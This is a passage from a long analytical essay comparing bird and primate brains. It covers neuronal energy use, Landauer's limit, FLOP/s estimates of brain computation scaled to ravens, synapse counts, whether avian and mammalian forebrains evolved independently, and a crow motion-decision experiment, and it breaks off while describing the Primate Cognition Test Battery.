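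Warmth reduces the excess sodium that enters a neuron with each spike, and by 37°C most of the possible saving has been made. Removing the remaining excess would cut the sodium that enters per spike by 29 percent. In the standard energy budgets described by *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, recovery from spikes takes nearly half of a neuron's energy, so the whole neuron would save about 15 percent. Pigeon neurons use 68 percent less energy than the mammalian average, so temperature can explain only a small part of the difference, at least by this mechanism. Warmth also makes neurons fire faster, which offsets part of the gain. Yu and colleagues found that spiking used the least total energy between 37 and 42°C, a range that includes the normal body temperatures of many mammals as well as birds.

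The effect of the brain's layout on energy use is harder to assess. Signals that travel shorter distances use less energy, and von Eugen suggested to Scientific American that bird brains may be organised so that neurons exchange signals more easily. Nobody has quantified the saving. The press release *Bird neurons use three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (2022) says the team had ideas about the mechanism but still needed to test them.

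In all of these explanations, a bird neuron does the same work with less energy. The remaining possibility is that it does less work, because it has fewer synapses (the junctions through which neurons pass signals) or fires fewer spikes. Herculano-Houzel cites an estimate that nearly 80 percent of a neuron's energy goes to signalling with glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, and 13 percent to maintaining the resting charge. A neuron that sent and received a third as many signals could therefore use about half as much energy with no other change.

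Von Eugen and colleagues conclude that bird neurons' low energy use does not impair signalling, but their scans measured glucose use, not signals. To tell whether the neurons signal as much on less energy or just signal less, researchers would need to record spikes and count synapses in the same regions whose glucose use they measure, and do the same in a mammal.

Behaviour gives a little indirect evidence about how active bird neurons are. The Transmitter's *Crows have brains ‘in the fast lane’* (2026) reports a study in which crows judged which way dots were moving on a screen. They decided accurately and about twice as fast as primates, including humans. A brain whose neurons were largely idle would be unlikely to do this. But short fibres alone could speed up a decision, and a decision that takes half the time may need fewer spikes in total. Crows' energy use per neuron is also unknown.

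Energy use is a loose measure of computation. A brain's energy consumption barely changes with what it is doing. Herculano-Houzel cites a rise of only 8 to 12 percent in energy production in the human visual cortex when a person looks at something. The energy an animal uses for a given task can also change with learning. In *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026) tracked glucose and calcium, a marker of neural activity, inside the neurons of mice as they learned. After the mice learned a task, their neurons used significantly less glucose to perform it, in some cases with no change in overall calcium activity. If the energy used for a task can fall this way in one mouse, a threefold difference in energy use between species is weak evidence of a threefold difference in computation.

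### How close brains come to Landauer's limit

The low energy use of bird neurons is also relevant to the claim that brains already run near the physical limit of energy efficiency. If that is true, chips cannot become much more efficient than brains at the same kind of work.

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A pigeon neuron, at 87 picowatts, uses enough energy to erase 29 billion bits per second at that limit. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* puts the average data rate of a nerve fibre at around 10 bits per second. By this simple comparison, neurons are more than nine orders of magnitude away from the limit.

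Cannell argues that the practical limit is far higher. A bit stored with only the minimum energy is useless because it is wrong half the time, and a reliable one needs up to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, some 50 times as much. Sending signals also takes energy. Cannell treats a wire or nerve fibre as a chain of elements about a nanometre long, each of which uses roughly that amount to pass on a bit. Sending one bit a millimetre then takes about 10⁻¹³ joules, and Cannell estimates that all the wiring in a human brain needs about 1 watt for reliable signals. The synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt, assuming that each multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength with a precision of up to 8 bits, which brings the total to at most about 2 watts. Cannell takes the brain's actual power to be around 10 watts and concludes that the brain is probably within an order of magnitude or so of the limit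 for its size. If the brain instead uses the 22 watts calculated from glucose, its power is about 11 times the 2-watt limit.

The weakest step is the wiring. Landauer's limit applies to erasing a bit, but a bit can be moved without being erased. The essay accepts that light and superconductors can carry signals with much less loss, but considers them impractical over such short distances. It supports the model by noting that the predicted energy per millimetre matches that of real wires in chips. This makes the figure a reasonable estimate for devices that signal as chips and neurons do, but a match with existing wires can't prove that better ones are impossible.

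The synapse estimate also depends heavily on the precision assumed. In the essay's model, an operation takes about 100,000 charge carriers at 8-bit precision but only about 1,000 at 5-bit precision, which the essay cites as a measured average for synapses in one brain region. Cannell replies that synapses vary and that the most precise ones account for most of the total.

The pigeon result partly tests the proposed limit. Cannell's minimum of 2 watts, divided among 86 billion neurons, is 23 picowatts per neuron. A human neuron uses 11 times that amount. A pigeon neuron with the same wiring and synapses would use about four times the minimum, which is compatible with the limit. But if pigeon neurons do as much work as mammalian ones, mammalian neurons use at least three times as much energy as the work requires. That would rule out the strongest version of the claim, that mammalian brains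 have no room left to improve, but not the weaker version, that they are "within an order of magnitude" of the limit.

Cannell's model also implies that neurons in smaller brains should use less energy, because their fibres are shorter. Mammals don't show this trend. A mouse's brain weighs less than half a gram and a human's about 1.5 kilograms, but their energy use per neuron differs by only 5 percent. Mouse neurons may use the energy they save on shorter fibres to send more signals, which would be possible if the energy available to each neuron were fixed. Pigeon neurons have only a third as much energy available, so they either use much less energy per signal or send fewer signals.

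## How many operations a bird brain performs

Neuron counts, like energy use, are only a rough guide to computation. Neurons fire at different rates, and one may combine inputs from 1,000 synapses while another combines inputs from 10,000. They also differ in how they process those inputs. Most signals arrive on the dendrites, the branches that lead to the cell body. Some dendrites do little more than pass the signals on, while others produce small spikes of their own.

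Brains might therefore gain computing power without gaining neurons. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses artificial networks in which each neuron has M memory units, which retain traces of earlier input for different lengths of time. The experimenters can vary M and the number of neurons independently. If evolution can do the same, counting neurons misses changes in what each neuron can compute.

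Researchers must decide which events in a brain count as operations before they can express its work in FLOP/s. Most count signals at synapses. Others work out how much computation it takes to imitate a single neuron and multiply by the number of neurons.

### Counting signals at synapses

The counting method multiplies four numbers:

FLOP/s = N × s × r × c,

where N is the number of neurons, s is the average number of synapses per neuron, r is the average number of spikes that reach a synapse each second, and c is the number of FLOP that a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one such spike. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy uses these values for the human brain:

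- about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses
- 0.1 to 1 spikes per synapse per second
- 1 to 100 FLOP per spike

Multiplying the low values gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high values gives 10¹⁷. Two of the four orders of magnitude between them come from the FLOP per spike, one from the synapse count, and one from the firing rate.

One FLOP is enough if a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, since a computer can do that with a single addition. In a real synapse, the effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for modeling this in 2010, and Carlsmith's figure of 100 covers that and includes a margin for unknown complications. Carlsmith adds another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which leaves the overall range about the same.

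The brain's energy supply keeps the average firing rate low. A neuron can fire more than 100 times a second, but the brain couldn't sustain averages of that order, which many older estimates assumed. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the human cortex averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie estimated the actual average at 0.16. Electrode recordings tend to suggest rates higher than this estimate, probably because they favour the most active cells.

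The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second, whether or not any input arrives. A simple model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane, takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If synapses also needed updating every millisecond, the model would perform 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ synapse updates a second, and each update might take several FLOP.

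Carlsmith's median estimate of the compute needed to match the brain is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and he gives less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* makes similar assumptions, with 0.5 spikes per synapse per second and fewer than ten operations per spike.

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 have not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second and adopts 10¹⁶, but warns that the question has "no canonical answer". *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, starts from the same number and raises it about thirtyfold for the hardest tasks, on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient. Both rely on Carlsmith, so neither independently supports the estimate. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) calls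 the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cites a 2008 range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰. But the report is about copying a brain's mechanisms, which may take far more detail than matching what the brain can do.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher estimates for the human brain, 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by one method and 6.2 × 10¹⁸ by another. The first method assumes that every neuron spikes 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the fastest rate its recovery time allows, and that each spike takes 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP. At an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the same formula gives 9 × 10¹² to 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is close to the lower half of Carlsmith's range. The high figures describe a brain with every neuron firing at its maximum rate, which would take more energy than any animal could supply.

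### Imitating a single neuron

A neuron may do much more with its inputs than add them up. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested this in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They fed random spikes into the 1,278 inputs of a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the mammalian cortex. They trained artificial neural networks to predict to the millisecond, from the same input, when the simulated cell would fire.

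A network with seven layers of 128 units did this accurately. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) reports that five to eight layers are needed. *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the brain research centre at the team's university, gives the requirement as 600 to 900 artificial units for one biological neuron. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels whose response to a signal depends on the voltage already present in the dendrite. When the team removed the NMDA currents from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

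In a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith uses an early version of the study to calculate how much computation the seven-layer network needs. The network performs about ten million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond of the neuron's activity. That is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons, which is two million times Carlsmith's median estimate for the whole brain.

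Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated cell with about 8,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about ten million in the earlier network. Their model stores past input in roughly 20 variables that fade over time, whereas the earlier network reprocessed a stretch of past input at each step. If each parameter again takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, a brain's worth of these models needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This is a thousandth of the earlier estimate for the same neuron, so the earlier figure mostly reflected a poor choice of network.

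Even the lower figure may be too high. Beniaguev and colleagues called their network's size an upper bound, and *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that its accuracy had nearly levelled off at four layers. The network also had the demanding task of predicting exactly when the neuron would spike. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, earlier work had reproduced a simulated neuron's average firing rate with only two layers, and nobody knows how often the brain depends on exact spike timing.

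A network that can predict a neuron may also be able to do many things the neuron can't. Carlsmith compares this to a supercomputer that predicts a hurricane. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing this directly by teaching a living cortical neuron a task their network can perform, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence for the high estimates.

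### From a human brain to a raven's

If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, scaling that figure down gives an estimate for a raven's brain, but the estimate depends on the quantity used for scaling. A raven has about 2.17 billion neurons and a human 86 billion, so scaling by neurons gives 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Scaling by energy use, about 0.2 watts for the raven's brain and 22 for the human's, gives 9 × 10¹². Scaling by pallial neurons, 1.2 billion for the raven and 16.3 billion for the human, gives 7.4 × 10¹³. The table gives the same estimates for the two ends of Carlsmith's range.

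| Scaled by | Raven's share of the human figure | Human brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | Human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Human brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.9% | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10¹² | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| All neurons | 2.5% | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Pallial neurons | 7.4% | 7.4 × 10¹¹ | 7.4 × 10¹³ | 7.4 × 10¹⁵ |

The result varies by a factor of eight depending on the scaling used and by a factor of 10,000 depending on the human figure used. Landauer's limit does little to narrow this range, because it allows 0.2 watts to erase about 7 × 10¹⁹ bits a second, a ceiling thousands of times higher than any figure in the table.

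Line 3 of the argument, that less brain means less computation, may not depend on the human figure, because it compares birds with non-human primates. If a raven neuron and a chimpanzee neuron do equal work, we can compare the two brains by counting neurons, without knowing how much work each neuron does. The raven then does about a thirteenth of the chimpanzee's computation if we count all neurons, and a fifth or a sixth if we count only those in the pallium. If computation is instead proportional to energy use, the raven does about a fortieth.

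How the macaw compares with the macaque depends on how computation is measured. They have about the same number of pallial neurons, so if each neuron does equal work, their pallia do about the same amount of computation. If computation is instead estimated from energy use, the macaw's brain does less than a fifth as much as the macaque's. Line 3 could therefore be true of ravens and chimpanzees but false of macaws and macaques.

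### Synapses and spikes in real bird neurons

Researchers can count synapses and record spikes to check whether bird and mammal neurons do equal work. Some of the most detailed counts come from the zebra finch, a small songbird. In *EM connectomics reveals axonal target variation in a sequence-generating network*, Kornfeld, Benezra and colleagues (2017) studied HVC, a region of the pallium that controls the timing of the bird's song. They traced the full dendrites of 15 neurons under a light microscope and counted synapses on other cells of the same type with an electron microscope. On average, a neuron had 3.2 millimetres of dendrite and about 1,930 synapses. About 59 percent of the synapses were inhibitory, meaning they make the receiving cell less likely to fire. In the mammalian cortex, the share is typically at most 20 percent.

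The finch count lies near the low end of the 1,000 to 10,000 synapses that Carlsmith assumes for an average human neuron. A large cortical neuron can have many more. *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration* models a pyramidal neuron with about 12 millimetres of dendrite and 26,000 excitatory synapses, 33 times as many as the finch cell's 786. That ratio probably overstates the difference between birds and mammals, because the modellers applied a synapse density measured in the cell's outermost branches to all of its dendrites. They did this partly because they needed a high density to get a realistic firing rate.

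*The songbird basal ganglia connectome* (Rother, Januszewski and colleagues, 2025) maps a block of Area X, a region below the zebra finch's pallium that the bird needs for learning its song. The block contains about 8,500 reconstructed neurons and 20 million synapses, or roughly 2,300 synapses per neuron, though many cells extend beyond the block. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* (Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues, 2013) maps the pigeon's whole forebrain much more coarsely, combining four decades of tracing studies into a diagram of 52 regions and 344 connections. The diagram shows only whether each connection is present, so it can't be used to count synapses.

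The HVC neurons that pace the song fire very sparsely. During a song, each either stays silent or fires a single burst at its own fixed moment. Kornfeld and colleagues cite an estimate that about 200 of some 40,000, or 0.5 percent, are active at any instant. But these neurons may not be typical, because keeping time for a fixed sequence is an unusual function, and the estimate only covers activity during song. The low energy use of pigeon neurons may also point to sparse firing, but signals that each use less energy could explain it too.

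The finch count allows an estimate for the raven that doesn't start from the human total:

1. If each of a raven's 2.2 billion neurons had 1,930 synapses, its brain would have about 4.2 × 10¹² synapses.
2. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per synapse per second, they would handle 4.2 × 10¹¹ to 4.2 × 10¹² spikes a second.
3. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, that makes about 4 × 10¹¹ to 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

The middle of this range, in orders of magnitude, is about 10¹³, close to the figures scaled down from the human brain. The agreement only weakly supports the estimate, which still uses mammalian values for the firing rate and the FLOP per spike, and takes its synapse count from one type of cell in a bird with a far smaller brain. None of these studies examined a crow or a parrot, and none measured an average for a whole pallium.

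### Synapses and model parameters

Learning adjusts the strengths of both a brain's synapses and an AI model's parameters, but the two store different amounts of information, so comparing their numbers directly instead of comparing FLOP/s can mislead. Estimates in Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits per synapse, while a standard floating-point number has 32 bits and a half-precision one has 16. In some theories of memory, each synapse also has several internal variables that change at different speeds, and neurons may learn by altering their ion channels as well as their synapses.

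Synapses and parameters also perform different numbers of operations. In an ordinary neural network, every parameter is used in a multiplication each time the network runs, even if the input is zero. A synapse passes on a signal only when a spike arrives, perhaps once every few seconds. Image-recognition networks often apply the same few parameters at every position in a picture, whereas an eye and brain need separate synapses for each position.

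Attempts to imitate a pyramidal neuron show how unstable any conversion rate between biological neurons and artificial networks is. The simulated neuron had 1,278 inputs. The 2021 network used 9.2 million parameters to imitate it, or about 7,200 per input, while the best model by Spieler and colleagues used about six.

A synapse stores its strength where it acts, while a chip must fetch each parameter from memory before using it. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that one graphics chip of 2021 could perform the operations of a human brain at the brain's slow pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory required. At five bits per synapse, storing the strengths of a raven's estimated 4.2 × 10¹² synapses would take about 2.6 terabytes, so a chip fast enough to match a raven might still have too little memory.

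## Whether bird and primate forebrains are independent designs

Even exact counts of neurons and synapses would not show how a brain arranges them. If crows and apes evolved their arrangements independently, the success of both is stronger evidence that workable designs are common. But if both inherited one arrangement from a common ancestor, evolution found it only once, and the second lineage adds little information.

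Suppose, using invented figures, that a lineage's chance of reaching ape-like ability is 1 in 2 if good designs are common and 1 in 100 if they are rare. One success is then 50 times as likely if good designs are common. A second, independent success multiplies the evidence by 50 again, so the two together favour common designs by a factor of 2,500. If the second lineage inherited the first one's design, it would have succeeded in either case, and the factor stays at 50.

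A trait shared by two species is homologous if they inherited it from a common ancestor and convergent if they evolved it independently. Bird and primate forebrains share traits of both kinds, and researchers disagree about which are which.

### Layers and clusters

About 90 percent of a primate's cerebral cortex is isocortex, a sheet with six layers of cells. Signals from the senses arrive mainly in the fourth layer, and the fifth and sixth send signals down to other parts of the brain. Vertical fibres connect the layers, while long horizontal fibres link distant areas. According to Güntürkün and colleagues, this layout helps the brain combine the features of an object. Neurons that are active at the same time strengthen their connections, so the look and sound of an object can become a single memory.

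Birds have no cortical sheet like that of mammals. In bird and mammal embryos, the pallium starts as four zones. The dorsal zone becomes the isocortex in mammals, but in birds it becomes the hyperpallium, which looks like a group of cell clusters. Most of the other clusters in the bird pallium lie beneath a fluid-filled cavity and form the dorsal ventricular ridge, or DVR, which includes the associative areas where crows have so many neurons. The DVR has no direct counterpart in mammals, and its functional areas don't have the same neighbours as those of the cortex.

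### Cortex-like wiring in pigeons and owls

Stacho and colleagues (2020) found that much of the bird pallium has layers after all. They used polarised light to see the direction of nerve fibres in thin slices of pigeon and barn owl brains, and tracers that travel along the fibres to see where they lead.

In the sensory areas, which make up more than half of the pallium's volume, fibres cross at right angles and form layers and columns. The same small circuit repeats from column to column. Long horizontal fibres link the columns to one another and to areas for memory, planning and movement. The circuits are nearly identical in pigeons and barn owls, although the two species are only distantly related.

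Güntürkün and colleagues point out two differences between the bird and mammalian circuits. In birds, the layer that receives sensory input also gets massive feedback from the rest of the circuit, while the corresponding layer in mammals gets little. The circuits in the DVR also have no output layer of their own, so their signals leave through a separate cluster, the arcopallium.

In the bird forebrain, only the sensory areas have layers and columns. The associative and motor areas, on which flexible behaviour depends most, are made up of clusters of neurons. Güntürkün and colleagues infer that a layered sheet may be the best way to represent input from the eyes, ears and skin, but that complex cognition doesn't require one. The second claim holds whether or not bird and primate forebrains are independent designs, because crows manage complex cognition without six layers. It is less certain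 that clusters compute differently from layers, because researchers know little about how the neurons inside them connect. The clusters could contain much the same circuit in a less orderly arrangement.

At a larger scale, the wiring of the pigeon forebrain resembles that of cats and macaques. Shanahan and colleagues tested whether their map of 52 regions forms a small-world network, in which neighbouring regions are densely linked but a signal can cross the network in a few steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the density of local links was 0.36 in the pigeon, compared with an average of 0.25 in random networks where each region kept its number of connections. The shortest route between two regions averaged 2.4 steps, compared with 2.3 in the random networks. The most central regions, through which many of the shortest routes pass, included parts of the hippocampus and an area that resembles the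 prefrontal cortex.

This similarity is weak evidence about intelligence. Güntürkün and colleagues note that many species, clever or not, have such networks, because every brain benefits from short communication routes. They would prefer to compare the wiring of clever and less clever species within the same class, such as crows and pigeons, but nobody has mapped a crow's forebrain in this way. Güntürkün took part in both the fibre study and the wiring map, so much of the evidence for a cortex-like bird brain comes from overlapping groups of researchers.

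### The bird's prefrontal area

The nidopallium caudolaterale, or NCL, lies at the back of the bird pallium and works much like a primate's prefrontal cortex. Both receive more dopamine-releasing fibres than any other part of the pallium. Dopamine signals that an action has succeeded, which helps the animal learn which information matters. Both also connect with all the other associative areas and with the areas that prepare movement.

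Individual neurons in the two areas also respond to similar things. Some NCL neurons respond to categories such as "long" and "short", some to a number of items, including zero, and others to an abstract rule the bird is following. *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020) reports that the activity of single neurons in crows matched whether the birds perceived a stimulus, although the neurons' first response depended mainly on how strong the stimulus was.

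The resemblance is especially close in working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while an animal uses it. Neurons in both areas stay more active while the animal remembers something it can no longer see. This activity looks steady when averaged over many trials, but in a single trial it comes in short bursts. In primates, fast "gamma" bursts occur when new information enters memory, and slower "beta" bursts suppress the gamma bursts. Güntürkün and colleagues report strong evidence of the same pattern in the NCL of crows.

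Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, describe two mechanisms that support working memory in both crows and primates. In the first, neurons excite one another in loops, which keeps a signal going after the stimulus has gone. The second is molecular and depends on NMDA receptors that contain a protein called GluN2B, which let calcium into the cells for a sustained period. NMDA receptors are also the channels that made the simulated cortical neuron so hard to imitate.

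Birds and mammals differ more in long-term memory. In mammals, the hippocampus and cortex exchange particular patterns of activity during sleep, which helps make memories last. Birds lack several of these patterns, as well as the connection between the hippocampus and the prefrontal area. Yet birds that hide food hold the records for memory among non-human animals, so the mammalian method of storing memories is not the only one that works.

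### Which cells birds and mammals inherited

Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that the NCL and the prefrontal cortex must have evolved separately, because the NCL belongs to the DVR and the prefrontal cortex grows from the dorsal zone. They assume that structures are homologous only if they grow from the same zone of the embryo. On that assumption, the NCL corresponds to part of the mammalian amygdala. A rival view is that ancestry should be traced through neuron types and their circuits. The same ancestral neurons could have ended up in layers in mammals and in clusters in birds, so the NCL could be related to the cortex.

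Genes provide some evidence on both sides. Colquitt and colleagues studied excitatory neurons in two areas of the DVR that songbirds use for singing. The neurons' transcription factors, which switch other genes on and off and help set a cell's identity, resembled those of cells from the mammalian ventral zone, a region that doesn't produce the isocortex. But the neurons strongly resembled those of the cortex in the genes that carry out their everyday functions. We'd expect this if cells of different origin had come to do similar jobs.

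Three papers published in *Science* in February 2025 extended the comparison to the whole pallium. Zaremba and colleagues' *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* compared the genes active in individual cells of the chicken pallium with those active in mouse and reptile cells. Birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with the other animals, and the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus are also similar. Excitatory neurons elsewhere in the pallium have diverged, though those of the mesopallium still resemble neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex, and some in the nidopallium are more like cells in the smell cortex. Neurons in the hyperpallium and nidopallium start in different zones but become more alike late in development.

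In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that control when genes are active, using neural networks trained to recognise each cell type's control patterns. They reached a similar result. Inhibitory neurons matched closely across species, excitatory neurons matched to varying degrees, and the mesopallium was again closest to the deep cortical layers.

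In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues tracked when and where neurons form in chick, gecko and mouse embryos. Neurons with the same role in a sensory circuit formed at different times and in different regions in the three animals. This is good evidence that the circuits evolved independently, because we'd expect birds and mammals to build them in more similar ways if they had inherited the finished circuit.

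These results suggest that the circuits evolved separately but that many of the cells share a common origin. None of the three studies sequenced a crow or a parrot, but the basic cell types are unlikely to differ much between bird species.

### Four features of clever brains

Güntürkün and colleagues look for the features that complex cognition requires by asking what clever birds and clever mammals have in common. They propose four:

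1. a large number of associative neurons in the pallium
2. an area that works like the prefrontal cortex
3. a dense supply of dopamine to the associative areas
4. working memory based on changing bursts of activity

They argue that all four evolved independently in the two lineages, and that a feature that evolved twice may be hard to replace. They describe the list as speculative and expect others to add to it. Possible additions are the links between the pallium and the cerebellum, and birds' high body temperature.

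The argument is weaker for features that ordinary birds also have. Pigeons have an NCL with a dense supply of dopamine, and crocodiles have one on a tiny scale. These features may be necessary for complex cognition, but they clearly aren't enough, and they can't explain why crows learn abstract rules faster than pigeons. Of the four features, only the number of neurons is known to separate crows from other birds.

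Crocodiles, the closest living relatives of birds, also have an NCL, so the common ancestor of the two groups probably had one. Crows and parrots would both have inherited it, so they count as one forebrain design, not two, even if their intelligence evolved separately.

### Two crows and a screen of moving dots

Philipp Schmidbauer and Andreas Nieder of the University of Tübingen published the most direct comparison of how birds and primates compute, an experiment on fast decisions, in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Two carrion crows watched dots on a touchscreen. Some dots moved together to the left or right, while the rest moved at random. The crow pecked a target on the side it thought the dots were moving towards, and got a mealworm if it was correct. Researchers have used this task with monkeys and humans for decades.

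The crows took about 235 milliseconds on average from the start of the motion to the peck. *Two Crows Took a Classic Psychology Test* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that they were free to take longer and that each had completed more than 100 training sessions. *Carrion crows make decisions twice as fast as primates* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that they were right 56 to 57 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent) when only 3 percent of the dots moved together, and nearly always right when the direction was clear.

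Schmidbauer and Nieder also recorded 248 neurons in the NCL. The neurons' activity differed according to the dots' direction about 70 milliseconds after the dots began to move, some 170 milliseconds before the peck. *NEURONS IN THE CROW NCL ACCUMULATE EVIDENCE DURING RAPID DECISION-MAKING* (Schmidbauer, 2026) adds that firing rates rose with the strength of the motion and reached about the same level each time the bird responded. The activity predicted the crow's choice even when the choice was wrong, or when all the dots moved at random and there was no right answer.

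This is the pattern that researchers had found in primates. It fits a model in which the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two thresholds, one for left and one for right. In the standard version of the model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2AkC)),

where C is the share of dots that move together, k is how quickly the animal extracts evidence from the motion, and A is the amount of evidence it requires before it decides. The total response time also includes the time that signals take to travel from the eye and the time the animal takes to move.

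A crow could therefore be faster than a monkey because it extracts evidence faster, requires less of it, or loses less time in seeing and moving. Requiring less evidence would also make it less accurate. If P is 56.5 percent when C is 0.03, then A times k is about 4.4. An animal that extracted evidence equally fast but required twice as much would be right about 63 percent of the time on the same displays. It would take about four times as long to decide on the hardest displays and twice as long on the easiest.

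Cockerill and Daily Baltic both report that the crows remained accurate when they responded quickly, which makes hasty guessing unlikely. But to rule out a lower threshold in crows than in primates, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of crows and primates on the same displays. Live Science's *Crows may make lightning-fast decisions, sometimes twice as fast as humans* notes that the human figures come from earlier studies. Monkeys in such experiments have usually answered with an eye movement, not a peck, and the displays and training may also differ. The two crows tested, both adult males, are also too few to represent crows in general.

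The recordings don't explain the speed either. They show evidence building up in the NCL, but they don't show which connections produce the build-up or whether it starts in the NCL or in an area that sends signals to it. *乌鸦视觉决策速度约为灵长类动物的两倍* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the team will look for the mechanism next. Like short fibres, fast vision could save time without reducing the number of operations in a decision.

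### Separate arrangements of inherited parts

Researchers describe the same similarities both as inherited and as independently evolved. Schmidbauer's summary of the crow experiment says that the principles of decision-making "are conserved" across distantly related vertebrates, which implies inheritance. Nieder told Live Science that evolution may have found similar solutions independently. Gogola and colleagues call the shared mechanisms of working memory an example of convergent evolution, but also write of the "conservation" of circuit concepts. Recordings from adult crows and monkeys can't show which explanation is right, because an inherited mechanism and a convergent one could produce the same activity. Adding up evidence until it reaches a threshold is also an efficient way to make decisions from noisy signals, so separate lineages might well evolve it independently.

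The common ancestor of birds and mammals already had a pallium with excitatory and inhibitory neurons, which sent spikes and communicated through synapses. It also had NMDA receptors, which help synapses grow stronger when two neurons are active together, and dopamine, which can reinforce the connections behind a successful action. The two lineages therefore probably share some of their basic learning rules, although nobody has fully worked out how either one learns. They differ in how they arranged these inherited parts into large circuits and how they enlarged those circuits over more than 300 million years.

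The invented figures from earlier show why this limits the inference. Suppose good designs are rare, with a chance of 1 in 100, because a lineage has a 1 in 50 chance of evolving suitable neurons and learning rules and then a 1 in 2 chance of arranging them well. Once the common ancestor has these parts, each descendant lineage has a 1 in 2 chance of a good design, the same as if good designs were common from the start. The success of birds would then provide no evidence about how hard the parts were to evolve.

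Birds and primates are therefore nearly independent examples of how a forebrain can be arranged, but both are built from vertebrate neurons. Their abilities are good evidence that a brain made of these neurons can support complex cognition without a six-layered cortex. They are much weaker evidence about systems with different components or ways of learning.

An octopus would be a more independent case, because its ancestors separated from ours before either lineage had a complex brain. Gogola and colleagues report that about two thirds of an octopus's neurons lie outside the central nervous system, mostly in its arms. But they also write that much of the older evidence on octopus behaviour is anecdotal and that tasks designed for land vertebrates are hard to adapt. Even an octopus shares neurons and synapses with vertebrates, so studying known animals cannot show whether intelligence is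 possible without them.

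## How birds and primates score on the same cognitive tests

Line 1 of the argument is that corvids and parrots match monkeys and apes on tests of cognition. Many such claims are based on separate experiments, in which birds and primates faced different puzzles under different conditions. Researchers have given few tests to both groups in nearly the same form. The broadest of these is the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a fixed set of physical and social tasks. The cylinder task tests only self-control, but researchers have used it with many more species. Ravens and apes have also taken similar tests of planning.

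### Eight ravens and a battery built for apes

Esther Herrmann and colleagues built the battery in 2007 to compare chimpanzees and orangutans with children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, and the children did much better on the social ones. By 2020, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, ten more primate species and four parrot species had taken all or part of it. The 16 tasks fall into six groups, called scales:

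- **Space:** An experimenter hides food under one of three cups, then swaps the cups or turns the tray, and the animal has to find the food.
- **Quantities:** The animal chooses between two amounts of food, sometimes after watching the experimenter add pieces to one of them.
- **Causality:** The animal uses physical clues, such as a rattle from a shaken cup or a bump under a cloth, to work out where the food is or which tool will bring it closer.
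- **Social learning:** A person shows how to get food out of a tube, and the animal has to copy the method.
- **Communication:** A person looks or points at the right cup, or the animal has to draw a person's attention to food.
- **Theory of mind:** The animal follows a person's gaze, or picks the cup that a person is trying and failing to open.

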